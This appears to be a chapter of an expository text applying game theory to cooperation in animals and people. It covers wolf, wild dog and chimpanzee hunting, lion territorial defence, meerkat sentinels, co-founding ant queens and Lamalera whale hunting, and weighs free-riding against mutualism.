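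In small groups, each additional wolf raised the odds of success by about 44% in every task, but the improvement stopped at three or four wolves. Above about that size, each additional wolf reduced the odds that a particular wolf would help to select an elk by about 16%, and the odds that it would help to seize one by about 34%. Seizing an elk is the most dangerous task, because a wolf at close range can be kicked, trampled or stabbed by antlers.

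This pattern alone does not prove that the wolves were free-riding. There is only so much room around one elk, and a wolf may fail to bite it because others got there first. Larger groups did not take longer to complete any of the tasks, which counts against crowding. The differences between wolves are more convincing:

- Breeding wolves, which had pups to feed, went on attacking and seizing elk in large groups more than non-breeders did.
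- Wolves held back from attacking and selecting more sharply when their companions were good hunters. If clumsy companions had been getting in the way, the opposite should have happened.
- A wolf that had attacked or selected elk earlier in the day was more likely to do so again, so the wolves were apparently not taking turns or resting.

The second result did not extend to seizing the elk, where the tendency ran the other way but was not statistically significant.

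The elk hunts look like a Snowdrift game with unequal players. At least one wolf has to make the kill, and the wolves that gain the most from getting food for pups do more of the hunting. Like the drivers in the Snowdrift game, the extra wolves wait when others are likely to succeed without them.

However, MacNulty and colleagues could not measure the most important comparison, between R and T. If wolves in large groups hold back, we cannot tell from the plateau in success how much a fifth wolf would have added by trying its hardest. It might have added nothing, or helped a great deal but at a risk not worth taking. They also did not measure how much each wolf ate or what it lost by making the effort.

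### Why bison are different

Two years later, in *Influence of Group Size on the Success of Wolves Hunting Bison*, MacNulty, Tallian and colleagues (2014) repeated the analysis for bison, the wolves' most formidable prey in Yellowstone, using 239 encounters. A lone wolf captured about 14% of the elk it attacked but only 1% of the bison. Each additional wolf, up to about 11, raised the odds of capturing a bison by 40%, and success may have kept rising in larger groups.

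The table applies these increases to the success rates of lone wolves. The results are approximate, because the researchers' statistical models also allowed for differences between packs.

| Wolves hunting | Chance of capturing an elk | Chance of capturing a bison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 1% |
| 2 | 19% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 33% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 33% | 10% |
| 11 | 33% | 23% |

When wolves hunt bison, later hunters add more to the chance of a capture than earlier ones. The second wolf adds 0.4 percentage points, while the eleventh adds about 5. If a pack of eleven shares whatever it catches, a wolf that attacks alone adds about 0.1% of a bison to its own expected meal, and a wolf that joins ten others adds about 0.5%. If the effort and danger of attacking are equivalent to losing between 0.1% and 0.5% of a bison, the game is a Stag Hunt. If the loss is greater, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and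 no wolf should attack.

These small returns may help explain why wolves in northern Yellowstone scavenge bison more often than they kill them. The true returns are even smaller, because "capture" here means biting and restraining the animal, and captured bison often escaped.

MacNulty and colleagues attribute the longer rise in success to greater cooperation. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because, for bison, they analysed the group's success rather than each wolf's effort. Also, 60% of the encounters took place in Pelican Valley, where only one pack lived. Elk left the valley in winter, so this pack had more reason than others to learn to hunt bison, and its experience might explain part of the difference between bison and elk hunts.

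Bison hunting does not seem to produce larger packs. The Pelican Valley pack averaged 10.6 wolves, compared with 10.0 in northern Yellowstone packs that mainly hunted elk. In Canada's Wood Buffalo National Park, where wolves live mostly on bison, packs averaged only 8.6. Arabian wolf packs therefore may not grow if they begin to hunt wild asses. Large prey may lead more members of an existing pack to join the hunt without giving additional wolves a reason to stay.

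### What ravens take

On Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior, wolves live almost entirely on moose in winter. Vucetich, Peterson and Waite (2004), in *Raven scavenging favours group foraging in wolves*, used winter records from 1971 to 1998, which included 558 wolf-killed moose. The amount killed per wolf was highest in pairs, and it was lower in larger packs than for lone wolves. By this measure, a third wolf should have left, yet packs had up to 18 members.

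Kinship did not solve the puzzle. Pack members are often relatives, but when Vucetich, Peterson and Waite applied Hamilton's rule to the feeding rates, the rule favoured evicting any grown offspring that could hunt for itself if the pack had at least two other wolves.

Their explanation was that ravens eat part of what wolves kill. Ravens were at virtually every carcass, usually in groups of 5 to 15. A large pack loses less of a moose to them than a pair does because it finishes the carcass faster. The researchers assumed that an adult moose provides 295 kilograms of food and that a wolf at a carcass eats 6.3 kilograms a day. If ravens remove 10 kilograms a day, a pair finishes the moose in 13 days and loses 44% of it, while a pack of ten finishes it in four days and loses 14%.

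Larger packs also kill more often. According to one of the curves that Vucetich and colleagues fitted to their records, a pack of ten makes about three times as many kills as a pair.

| | Pair | Pack of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Meat per wolf per day without ravens | 10.9 kg | 6.8 kg |
| Meat per wolf per day if ravens take 10 kg a day | 6.1 kg | 5.8 kg |

In this calculation, ravens remove nearly all of the pair's advantage. Vucetich and colleagues fitted a different curve to the amount killed per wolf and found that wolves in the largest packs did best. That stronger conclusion depends on the choice of curve and on how much the ravens take. The researchers did not measure losses to ravens on Isle Royale, so they assumed 2 to 20 kilograms a day based on studies elsewhere.

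Ravens also make free-riders less of a burden. Suppose a third wolf joins a pair and eats without hunting. Without ravens, all of the 98 kilograms it eats from a moose come from the other two wolves' shares. With ravens taking 10 kilograms a day, it eats 64 kilograms, of which about 28 would otherwise have gone to the ravens. Its companions therefore have less reason to drive it away, but the newcomer still has no added reason to help with the hunt. Losses to ravens can therefore explain why wolves live in large packs, but not which game they play when they find a moose.

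Vucetich and colleagues used pack size as group size, which was reasonable for their purpose because the whole pack on Isle Royale is usually present at a hunt and feeds on the kill. Pack size would be the wrong measure of the number of hunters, though, because Yellowstone wolves can be present at a hunt and hold back.

*Effect of Sociality and Season on Gray Wolf (Canis lupus) Foraging Behavior* also found that Yellowstone wolves in larger packs got less food each. In June and July, the wolves killed about 4.5 kilograms per wolf per day, a quarter more than the estimated 3.6 they needed, yet wolves lose weight in summer. One possible reason is that bears scavenged at about half of the large carcasses. Counting kills can therefore overestimate how much the hunters eat.

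### Counting the cost of the chase

Counts of kills also don't measure any effort that animals save by hunting together. Scott Creel and Nancy Creel made this point in 1995 after following 905 hunts by African wild dogs in Tanzania's Selous Game Reserve, which ended in 404 kills. Larger packs succeeded more often, were more likely to kill several animals at once, took larger prey and had shorter chases. As a result, each dog in a larger pack got more meat per kilometre of hunting. Scott Creel later calculated that the net energy gained per dog also rose with pack size.

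Larger prey accounted for much of this. Packs with fewer than nine adults mostly killed impala, which averaged 32 kilograms, while larger packs mostly killed wildebeest, which averaged 93. As packs grew from 3 adults to 20, the average weight of their prey tripled.

In *Achilles' heel of sociality revealed by energetic poverty trap in cursorial hunters*, Rasmussen, Gusset and colleagues also found a benefit, but only up to a certain pack size. In their model, based on data from 22 packs, net energy intake rose rapidly up to five dogs, peaked at ten and then declined. Larger packs had shorter chases and caught larger prey, but they spent more time foraging.

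Creel and colleagues tested whether the Selous pattern still holds in two parts of Zambia, where poaching has reduced the number of large prey. They fitted 16 dogs in 13 packs with collars that recorded movement 40 times a second, and separately recorded 346 kills. Larger packs did not take larger prey. In Selous, 47% of the kills made by packs of nine or more adults were wildebeest, but in Zambia only about 2% of the kills by packs that size were large antelopes. Dogs in larger packs also travelled farther and used more energy, after allowing for prey density and the presence of lions.

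Distance and effort increased only slightly with pack size, by about 0.05 standard deviations for each standard deviation in pack size. The comparison with Selous also involves different places and decades, and wildebeest had never been common in one of the two Zambian areas. The safest conclusion is that large packs lose an important advantage where they have no large prey to catch. This would be expected if the benefit of an extra hunter depends on the prey, so a result from one reserve may not apply to another, or to the same reserve thirty years later.

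None of these wild dog studies shows which game the dogs are playing, because they compare packs, not dogs that hunted with dogs that held back. In Zambia, the team usually collared one dog per pack, assuming that the pack moves as a unit. Hubel, Myatt and colleagues (2016), in *Energy cost and return for hunting in African wild dogs and cheetahs*, collared all six adults of a pack in northern Botswana and recorded 1,119 chases. Most were short, fast and unsuccessful, unlike the long pursuits for which the species is known. Collaring every adult can show whether each one is running, which is a first step towards measuring free-riding. But six dogs chasing at the same time might be working together or might each be after a different impala, so a researcher would also have to show that one dog's movements depended on another's.

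Wolves that join a hunt use energy and risk injury, and the risk of injury may matter more. On Isle Royale, a chase lasts up to 10 minutes, and a running canid may burn energy at 25 times its resting rate. By Vucetich and colleagues' figures, ten minutes at that rate uses the energy in about 0.1 kilograms of moose meat. Large packs chase about 18 moose for every one they kill, so each wolf uses at most the energy in 1.7 kilograms of meat per kill. In a pack of 16, this is about 9% of an equal share of an adult moose. But moose also crack wolves' ribs and skulls. Researchers who count the energy used in running but leave out injuries could therefore conclude that joining a hunt is worthwhile when it is not.

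### Meat and roles among chimpanzees

In the Taï forest, male chimpanzees hunt red colobus monkeys in trees 40 to 50 metres high. A colobus can escape onto branches too thin for a chimpanzee, so the hunters try to surround it. Boesch describes four roles. Drivers follow the monkeys to keep them moving in one direction, blockers climb trees to close off escape routes, chasers try to catch a monkey by outrunning it, and ambushers wait where they expect a monkey to arrive.

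Boesch counted a chimpanzee as a hunter only if it put itself where it could make a capture, usually by climbing towards the monkeys, and counted any others present as bystanders. Some researchers elsewhere had counted every chimpanzee present as a hunter, including those that only watched. That method would hide free-riding, because it counts free-riders as hunters.

At Taï, 84% of hunts involved more than one hunter, and in 77% of these group hunts the chimpanzees took different, complementary roles. Boesch reported in 1994 that hunters there got more meat than bystanders, and got the most when three to five hunted together. At Gombe in Tanzania, 36% of hunts were group hunts. The trees there are only about 15 metres high, and lone hunters succeeded in about half of their attempts, within four minutes. Bystanders at Gombe got as much meat as hunters did.

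This comparison fits Boesch's two conditions for stable cooperation, since at Taï lone hunters have a low success rate and chimpanzees that don't hunt receive only a limited share. Gombe looks more like a Snowdrift game, because one hunter has a good chance of success, a second can add little, and chimpanzees that wait are not penalized.

A closer look at who eats at Taï complicates the picture. Boesch recorded how long each chimpanzee spent eating after a successful hunt.

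| Role in the hunt | Average minutes spent eating |
|---|---|
| Made the capture | 58.6 |
| Ambushed after predicting how other hunters would affect the monkey's movements | 54.3 |
| Ambushed from a tree before the monkey arrived | 44.8 |
| Bystander | 27.8 |
| Waited below a tree until the monkey arrived | 27.3 |
| Drove or chased the monkeys | 24.2 |

Drivers and chasers that caught nothing ate for no longer than bystanders, although driving and chasing made up two thirds of all hunting moves. Hunters overall gained more than free-riders, but an individual driver did not necessarily gain more.

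Driving could still be worthwhile because these figures come only from successful hunts. If a driver raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, for example, he eats for about 14.5 minutes per hunt on average, compared with 11.1 if he had stayed on the ground. To know whether R exceeds T for drivers, a researcher would have to measure both how much a driver improves the chance of a kill and how much effort climbing takes. Driving may also be useful practice, since males begin to hunt effectively at about age 10 but take roughly 20 more years to become reliable ambushers.

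Boesch interprets the differences in eating as a social rule that rewards useful contributions. A simpler explanation would be that captors and ambushers eat more because they are closest to the carcass. He replies that chimpanzees barely eat during the first excited minutes after a capture, which gives the others time to gather. Rank also doesn't seem to decide who eats at Taï, since dominant males rarely steal prey and get less meat than hunters do. These are good replies, but minutes spent eating are an imperfect measure of how much meat each chimpanzee gets, because one may have a larger piece or eat faster than another.

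Baboons in one group at Gilgil in Kenya stopped hunting after their main hunter could no longer keep his catch. For a time, the dominant male did most of the hunting and others joined in, content with scraps. After he lost his position, his successor stole everything he caught. The former dominant male stopped hunting, and so did the others. Theft had reduced S until it no longer exceeded P. This was only one group, but the hunting stopped soon after the thefts began.

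#### Males that start the hunt

Gilby and colleagues offered a different account in 2015, based on chimpanzee communities at Gombe and at Kanyawara in Uganda. They identified a few "impact hunters", males that hunted unusually readily and whose presence made a group hunt more likely. These males tended to attack first. Gilby and colleagues argued that the first attack disrupts the monkeys' defences and creates opportunities for males reluctant to start a hunt. They considered this a by-product mutualism because the first hunter attacks for its own benefit.

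The idea explains how hunting can start in a Stag Hunt, where nobody wants to go first. In the first Stag Hunt example, hunting subtracted 3 from a hunter's payoff, and a lone hunter lost 2. Suppose that one male is so bold or skilled that hunting subtracts only 0.5 from his payoff. He gains 0.5 by hunting alone, so he starts. The other male then gets 5 by joining and only 1 by watching, so he joins. One unusual individual is enough to get both hunting, without any reward for helping or punishment for staying behind.

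Boesch's account and the impact-hunter hypothesis mostly concern different stages of the hunt and different populations. Meat-sharing rules could explain why Taï chimpanzees keep working once a hunt has started, while impact hunters could explain how hunts begin in places where bystanders also get meat. Researchers could test which game fits by observing the same males with and without an impact hunter present, and recording both whether they hunt and how much meat they get. If they join only after he has attacked, the payoffs for most males are those of a Stag Hunt. If they hunt less when he is there, they are leaving the work to him, as in a Snowdrift game.

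### Partners of different species

Groupers and giant moray eels in the Red Sea provide one of the clearest cases of by-product mutualism. *Fishy Cooperation* (De Waal, 2006) describes a study of them by Redouan Bshary and colleagues. Groupers hunt in open water, so their prey can escape into crevices in the reef, while morays hunt inside the crevices, so their prey can escape into open water. When the two hunt together, neither place is safe for the prey.

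Both predators catch more this way, and each swallows its prey whole, so a partner that does nothing has no carcass to share. This removes the usual reward for free-riding and makes it likely that R exceeds T for both species. The animals' bodies and habits determine their roles, so neither has to learn a new task or decide which of them will do it.

Bshary and colleagues found that groupers and morays spent more time together than expected by chance. This alone could mean that both were attracted to the same prey, or that one was following the other. The stronger evidence is that a grouper shakes its head close to a resting moray, the moray leaves its crevice, and the two set off together. Groupers did this more when they were hungry, as would be expected if they were recruiting a hunting partner.

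Like the cliff swallow's call, the head shake benefits the grouper only if its partner responds, so the partnership may include some pseudo-reciprocity. The hunting itself is by-product mutualism in the strict sense only if each species also gains by hunting when the other is present but inactive. This seems likely, since groupers and morays both hunt alone.

Groups of octopuses and reef fish seem to involve more conflict. In 2024, Eduardo Sampaio and colleagues tracked hunting groups of day octopuses and several species of fish in three dimensions. Fish, especially goatfish, mostly determined where the group explored, while the octopus determined whether and when the group moved. Octopuses also punched some of their companions, which the researchers interpreted as a way of controlling partners. An octopus would have little reason to punch fish that helped it simply by hunting for themselves,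 so the punches suggest that some fish take food without contributing much. A single hunting group may therefore contain both by-product mutualists and free-riders.

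## Judging why animals and people join teams

Octopuses and the fish that hunt with them play different roles in the group. Anderson and Franks (2001), in *Teams in animal societies*, defined teams by this kind of division. Under their definition, a team task succeeds only if different individuals perform different subtasks at the same time.

Anderson and McMillan, in *Of Ants and Men*, use the ant *Pheidole pallidula* as an example of teamwork. When a strange ant enters the nest, several small workers pin it down while a large worker, which has stronger jaws, cuts off its head. They also cite a stricter view of human teams, under which a tennis doubles pair counts as a team but a Davis Cup squad does not, because the squad's result is only the sum of separate matches.

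The definition describes the task, not the motives of those who perform it, but it limits the possible games. Suppose a task has two roles, each useless without the other, and each partner gains b if the task succeeds and loses c by working. An animal that withholds its effort gets nothing whatever its partner does, so T and P are both 0, while R is b − c and S is −c. If b is greater than c, this is a Stag Hunt, and neither partner can gain by free-riding. Free-riding becomes possible when a group has more members than the task needs, or when one animal can do much of the work alone.

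Many groups that people would call teams don't meet the definition. Two lions that walk side by side towards an intruder, for example, don't meet it because both are doing the same thing. As with hunting, joining a group and taking part in its work are separate decisions. In *Integrating cooperative breeding into theoretical concepts of cooperation*, Bergmüller, Johnstone and colleagues make this point about animals that help raise others' young. In some species individuals stay in a group without helping, and in others they help without staying.

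Among army ants the two decisions are nearly the same. According to Anderson and McMillan, an ant joins others that are carrying prey if its help speeds them up, and it probably drops out if the load then moves faster than the traffic on the trail. Kin selection is still the leading explanation for this sort of work in insect colonies, where workers help rear their relatives. Lions are more informative about the other explanations, because male partners may be brothers or strangers.

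### Male lions that answer a roar

Male lions form coalitions that live with a pride of females and drive off rival males, which may kill cubs. In *Cooperation in male lions*, Grinnell, Packer and Pusey (1995) played recorded roars to 15 coalitions in the Serengeti to simulate rivals and test whether males cooperate because of kinship, reciprocity or mutualism. If kinship mattered, related partners should have been more willing to approach than unrelated ones. Males cooperating through reciprocity should have watched their companions and held back when one of them did. Males cooperating through mutualism should have approached regardless of what their companions did.

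*Modes of Cooperation During Territorial Defense by African Lions* (Grinnell, 2002) describes how researchers hid a loudspeaker 200 metres from lions and played roars shortly before sunset. The roars came from lions that lived more than 30 kilometres away or had died before the listeners were born. In a separate comparison, five coalitions that heard an absent partner stayed where they were or roared back, while all ten that heard a stranger approached in silence. The lions were therefore responding to an apparent intruder and not just to a noise.

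When the two sides were similar in size, the residents approached in all 28 trials. A single male facing three roaring strangers approached in five of eight trials. Males took longer to reach the loudspeaker when they were fewer or the intruders more numerous, but their relatedness made no significant difference. Unrelated partners did not glance back at each other more than relatives did, nor did they spend more of the approach side by side.

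Grinnell and colleagues concluded that the male lions were cooperating through mutualism. Companions approaching together is weak evidence for this, because two reciprocators that had always cooperated would do the same. The behaviour of lone males is better evidence. A male whose partners are elsewhere still defends the pride for all of them, so his approach suggests that S exceeds P.

It is harder to show that R exceeds T. Grinnell argues that a male who lets his partner fight alone may lose that partner and, as a result, the pride. A coalition holds a pride for only about 2.8 years on average, so many males get only one chance to breed in their lives, and finding a new partner can take years. This is another example of the boomerang effect, because the companion's death would also harm the defector.

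Yet five of the eight coalitions that the researchers tested more than once had a male that consistently lagged behind. These males lagged further in thick cover, where companions would find them harder to see, but not when the odds were worse. Their leaders did not watch them more closely in thick cover. Grinnell suggests that the leaders trusted them to help if a fight began. Experiments with a loudspeaker cannot test this because no fight takes place.

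Male chimpanzees that raid neighbouring communities may have similar payoffs. Attackers that greatly outnumber their victim run little risk, and their community can take over land and females. Grinnell knew of no sign that males defected during such raids. But the raiders are often relatives, so kin selection remains a possible explanation.

### Lionesses that lag behind

Lionesses defend a territory that passes down through generations, and they are more cautious than males. In a playback study by Karen McComb and colleagues, lionesses consistently approached only when they outnumbered the intruders. Robert Heinsohn and Craig Packer later played the roars of strange females to eight prides between 6 and 15 times over two years. They reported in 1995 that some females regularly led the approach while others regularly lagged.

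Heinsohn and Packer also tested six leaders, each paired once with another leader and once with a laggard. The table gives averages calculated from the individual results that Grinnell reproduces.

| | With another leader | With a laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the leader to cover the first 100 metres | 110 seconds | 192 seconds |
| How far behind the companion was at that point | 10 seconds | 72 seconds |
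| Number of times the leader glanced back | 1.0 | 4.3 |

The leaders evidently knew which companions were unreliable, so they had the memory that reciprocity requires. But they did not punish the laggards by refusing to go on without them. They reached the loudspeaker well ahead. If the intruder had been real, they would have faced her alone for about a minute.

Among the twelve laggards, Heinsohn and Packer found three patterns:

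- Three lagged least when their help was most needed.
- Three lagged most when their help was most needed.
- Six behaved much the same whatever the odds.

Strict by-product mutualism does not explain laggards well, since it implies that every lioness should do best by joining in. A Snowdrift game explains them better. A leader that advances beside a laggard behaves as if advancing alone is better than neither advancing (S > P), and the laggard behaves as if letting the other advance alone is better than advancing together (T > R). The benefit of lagging also depends on how many others lag. As Grinnell points out, if too few females lead, the pride loses its territory and they all suffer.

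The three females that helped when needed fit a Snowdrift game particularly well. The six with fixed habits can fit too, because a stable mixture may consist of individuals that always work and others that never do. The three that held back when most needed are harder to explain, but they may have been avoiding the danger, which was also greatest then.

The leaders' slower pace also complicates the Snowdrift explanation, because in a simple Snowdrift game an animal has more reason to work when its partner does not. These leaders kept going but became more hesitant, which suggests that each lioness's advance is safer or more effective when another is beside her, as in a Stag Hunt. Researchers could distinguish the two games by playing roars to two laggards together. If one goes forward, the game is probably Snowdrift, and if both stay put, it may be a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma.

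Other explanations of lagging have little support. Laggards might contribute to the pride in other ways, but there is no evidence that they lead hunts. Leaders might be better fighters, but they were no larger than laggards. A female's tendency to lead or lag also seems to be fixed by eight months of age, long before she is fully grown.

Leaders might also gain more from the territory. However, lionesses have no dominance hierarchy, and *Egalitarianism in Female African Lions* (Packer, Pusey and Eberly, 2001) found that companions consistently raise similar numbers of surviving young. A stable Snowdrift mixture would produce equal success, but so would lagging that made no difference to reproduction, so this finding does not distinguish between the two.

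Kinship probably matters more among female lions than among males. *A Molecular Genetic Analysis of Kinship and Cooperation in African Lions* (Packer, Gilbert and colleagues, 1991) used DNA fingerprinting to show that female companions are always close relatives. This helps explain why leaders tolerate laggards, whose cubs share some of the leaders' genes. But it makes the lagging harder to explain, because a laggard exposes her own relative to danger.

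Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022) presents the lionesses as an example of group selection in the wild. Prides with more leaders could do better than prides with fewer, even if leaders did worse than laggards within each pride. But group selection is not needed to explain why a lioness leads if she would lose more by staying behind than by advancing. Whether she would depends on whether S exceeds P, and nobody has measured either payoff by the number of cubs that survive.

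#### What is at stake

The difference between males and females may come from the value of what they are defending. Take two lions facing one intruder. They keep the disputed ground 20% of the time if neither confronts her, 70% of the time if one does and 90% if both do. Confronting her costs a lone defender 3, and costs each of two defenders 1.5. If the ground is worth V to each lion, then

R − T = 0.2V − 1.5 and S − P = 0.5V − 3.

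| Value of the ground | R | S | T | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 7 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 1.4 | Snowdrift |
| 10 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | By-product mutualism |

These numbers are invented, but they show how the same confrontation can be a Snowdrift game for a lioness, who may lose a strip of land, and by-product mutualism for a male, who may lose everything. Consistent with this, Grinnell reports that females seem readier to approach when outnumbered in the Ngorongoro Crater, where lions are crowded and compete harder for land, than in the Serengeti.

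A lion that hangs back may also lose a valuable companion, which could die fighting alone. Suppose this risk lowers the laggard's payoff by another 1 on average, so that T falls by 1 in every row. The game then changes from Snowdrift to by-product mutualism when the ground is worth 7, and from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt when the ground is worth 5. Each companion matters less in prides that are already larger than the best size for raising cubs, which Grinnell gives as 3 to 10 females, so lagging should be more common there.

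Hauert describes a similar temptation among musk oxen, which form a defensive line to protect their young from wolves. Each ox would be safer in the second row, but if they all moved back, no front row would remain. As with the lionesses, an observer would need to know whether an ox gains by stepping forward when the line is about to fail.

### Who joins a male coalition

The roaring experiments show how males behave once they have partners, and records of which males gain a pride help explain why they look for partners. The table combines two sets of records that Grinnell reports from the Serengeti and Ngorongoro.

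| Males in the coalition | Coalitions that gained a pride | Average time in residence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 29 | 14 months |
| 2 | 13 of 26 | 27 months |
| 3 | 9 of 17 | 42 months |
| 4 or more | 16 of 20 | 72 months |

Multiplying the two columns gives an average residence of about half a month for a lone male and about 13 months for a pair. A male in a pair would therefore do better than a lone male even if he got only a tenth of the pair's matings. The comparison is rough because males without partners may also be weaker or unluckier in other ways. But the gap is so wide that an unrelated male has an obvious selfish reason to join.

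The reason is less obvious in larger coalitions of male lions. Packer and colleagues found that reproductive success becomes more uneven among males as coalitions grow, that males rarely form large coalitions with non-relatives, and that they act as non-breeding helpers only among close relatives. Grinnell adds that unrelated males join only pairs and trios, and that coalitions of four or more consist entirely of relatives. Kinship can therefore influence which coalition a male joins, though it does not seem to influence how he responds to a roar.

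#### Unequal shares in Gir

Asiatic lions in India's Gir forests share matings much less equally. In *Selfish partners*, Chakrabarti and Jhala (2017) followed 21 males, alone or in coalitions of two to four, and recorded 127 matings and 44 shared meals. In each coalition, the most successful male got about 72% of the matings and the second about 25%. In larger coalitions, the lowest-ranking males got 1% or 2%. The dominant male also ate 47% more than his partners from shared kills and fed first from small carcasses, even if another male had made the kill.

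Chakrabarti and Jhala attribute the difference from the Serengeti to scarcer resources. Prides in Gir average two adult females, compared with six in the Serengeti, and another female of the same pride was fertile during only two of the 127 matings. When one male is mating, his partner therefore seldom has another female to mate with. The usual prey is the chital, a deer that weighs about 45 kilograms and does not provide much meat for several males.

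Subordinates could still gain by staying. Males in pairs had an 85% chance of keeping their territory for another year, compared with 47% for single males. A subordinate who gets a quarter of his pair's matings therefore does better than a single male if the pair gets more than about 2.2 times as many matings as the single male. Chakrabarti and Jhala multiplied each male's mating rate by his chance of keeping his territory and found that subordinates in pairs did far better than single males. Males ranked third or lower did no better than single males, so the researchers expected pairs to be the best size.

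Lower-ranking males in the larger coalitions might still benefit through their brothers. In *The role of kinship and demography in shaping cooperation amongst male lions*, Chakrabarti, Kolipakam and colleagues (2020) tested DNA from 23 males in ten coalitions. Gir lions are so inbred that even distant animals look related, so the researchers used known littermates and unrelated lions for comparison. In five of the seven coalitions of two, the males were unrelated. Each of the three larger coalitions included at least two littermates.

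The researchers then gave each male credit for the matings of his relatives. They counted a quarter of a full brother's matings, so a male with 2% of the matings whose brother had 72% would score 2 + 0.25 × 72 = 20. On this measure, low-ranking males in large coalitions did better than single males, and their scores were about three times as high as on their own matings alone.

The size of this benefit is uncertain. Under Hamilton's rule, a brother's cub would count half as much as one's own, which would raise the score further, but only the additional cubs that the subordinate's help made possible would count. If the dominant male would have had most of his matings anyway, crediting his brother with a share of all of them makes the score too high. To measure the indirect benefit, a researcher would need to compare the dominant's success with and without his brother's help.

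Even if brothers make the best partners, many male lions have none. Chakrabarti and colleagues estimated a 10% chance that two male siblings would survive long enough to leave their pride, compared with 38% for a single male. Of 37 coalitions seen in Gir, 68% were pairs, 19% were single males (counted as coalitions of one) and 13% had three or more males. The most common coalition size is therefore not necessarily the best one.

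Chakrabarti and colleagues also had records of 28 territorial conflicts, which show what happens when opponents can fight back. In 17% of 40 comparisons of partners' responses, one male abandoned the other, typically when the opponents outnumbered them. Related and unrelated partners were equally reliable. This supports the playback results in a different population, although with so few desertions the researchers could have missed a modest effect of kinship.

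Equal shares may make alliances last longer. Wilkinson, in *Cooperation*, compares bottlenose dolphins, whose males form long-lasting alliances and seem to mate equally often, with baboons, whose alliances are brief and give the dominant ally priority. But lasting partnerships can also be very unequal, as among the Gir lions. A subordinate only needs to get more than he could alone, even if that is less than half.

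### Meerkats on guard

Meerkats take turns watching for predators. In *Selfish sentinels in cooperative mammals*, Clutton-Brock, O'Riain and colleagues (1999) tested a simpler explanation for this than an exchange of favours. Once a meerkat has eaten enough, its own best choice may be to go on guard if no other animal is already guarding.

They found that meerkats guarded from safe sites and that solitary animals also spent time on guard. Group members rarely took two turns in a row, but they followed no regular rota. The researchers then changed how hungry the animals were. *Guarding Behavior in Meerkats*, Short's teaching exercise based on the study, describes two of the tests. In one, the researchers gave ten meerkats 25 grams of hard-boiled egg each and compared their guarding with what they had done on five earlier days without egg. In the other, they fed some animals in six groups every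 day for 30 days and compared them with unfed members of the same groups. Extra food made meerkats guard more and return to guard sooner.

This is good evidence that what a meerkat loses by guarding is mostly feeding time. It also shows how one meerkat can face several different games in a morning. Suppose the first guard gains 2 units of safety for itself, and a second guard gains only 0.5. A hungry meerkat that would lose 3 units by not feeding should never guard. After a meal, when it would lose only 1 unit, it should guard if nobody else is doing so, as in a Snowdrift game. When it is so full that it would lose only 0.2, it should guard whatever the others do, which is by-product mutualism.

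Hunger also determines which meerkat stands guard. The one that has eaten most recently loses the least by not foraging, so it guards first. By the time it is hungry, another has eaten and can take over. The meerkats therefore appear to take turns, though none of them has to remember who guarded last.

Solitary meerkats also guard, which is useful evidence about guarding in groups because a guard's head start to shelter, unlike a hunter's meat, does not shrink when others share the warning. But a lone meerkat has no companions to dilute its risk or spot a predator first, so it may gain more from guarding than a group member would. Its behaviour shows that guarding can benefit the guard, but not that every turn on guard in a group does so.

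Reciprocity does not fit well with the absence of a rota, but it is still possible, because animals could exchange favours irregularly and give more when it is easy for them. A test would be to stop one well-fed meerkat from guarding and see whether the others later guard less when it is foraging beside them. Kin selection could also add to the benefit of guarding, and it may matter more for the alarm call, which the selfish explanation of guarding does not cover.

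### Queens that found a nest together

In several species of ants and termites, queens that are distantly related or unrelated start a nest together. Wilkinson reports that these colonies tend to grow faster than those with a single founder, and are more likely to survive and produce offspring that can breed. The average queen often reproduces more, too. In most cases the queens eventually fight until only one is left, but in some species several may live together for much longer.

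At first, the queens share the danger that their young colony will fail, but once it is established, the greatest threat to each queen is the others. Their early cooperation does not depend on future repayment, because most of them will not live to receive it.

The earlier rule for hunters that share a single carcass applies here too. If only one of n queens survives and all have the same chance, joining is worthwhile when it makes the colony more than n times as likely to succeed as a lone queen's. For example, a lone queen might succeed 5% of the time and a pair's colony 15%. Each queen in the pair then has a 7.5% chance of ending up with a successful colony, so both should join.

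Wilkinson suggests that both queens gain from nesting together because neither can tell who will win the fight. In the example, a queen that knew she had only a 30% chance of winning would succeed 4.5% of the time if she shared a nest, so she should nest alone. Her stronger partner would then lose her help.

These results concern the decision to join, but a queen that has joined may be tempted to save her strength for the fight. If she does less work, the colony's chance of success might fall from 15% to 12%, but her chance of winning might rise from 50% to 65%. She would then succeed 7.8% of the time instead of 7.5%, so T would exceed R. Her hard-working partner would succeed 4.2% of the time. If both held back and the colony's chance of success fell to 8%, each would succeed 4% of the time. That is less than the hard-working partner's 4.2%, so this would be a Snowdrift game. If the colony's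 chance were 9% instead, each would succeed 4.5% of the time, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Low relatedness rules out kin selection as the main explanation for joining, and faster colony growth is evidence that queens benefit directly. To find out which game the queens play inside the nest, a researcher would have to measure how much each queen works and whether the harder worker is more likely to lose the fight.

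### The whale hunters of Lamalera

In Lamalera, a village in Indonesia, crews of 8 to 14 men hunt whales for food. The harpooner and the rest of the crew must do different jobs together, so the hunt comes close to Anderson and Franks's definition of a team. In 2002, Michael Alvard and David Nolin argued that these hunters face a coordination problem rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. A man can do well by joining a crew if enough others join too, but otherwise he would do better to fish by himself.

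This is a Stag Hunt because a man's best choice depends on whether he expects enough others to join. Suppose he gets 3 units of food a day by fishing alone, 5 as a member of a full crew, and nothing in a crew with too few men. Joining is the better choice if he thinks the chance of a full crew is above 60%.

This depends on how the village divides the meat. If every man received an equal share whether or not he took part, a man who expected a full crew without him could catch his own fish and still collect some whale, for a total of 8, so he would be tempted to leave the hunting to others. Alvard (2002), in *Carcass ownership and meat distribution by big-game cooperative hunters*, found that Lamalera follows agreed rules that largely prevent this. A man earns a share mainly by contributing as a hunter, as a craftsman or as a corporate member. Someone who stays ashore can therefore receive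 meat without free-riding, because he may have contributed in another way.

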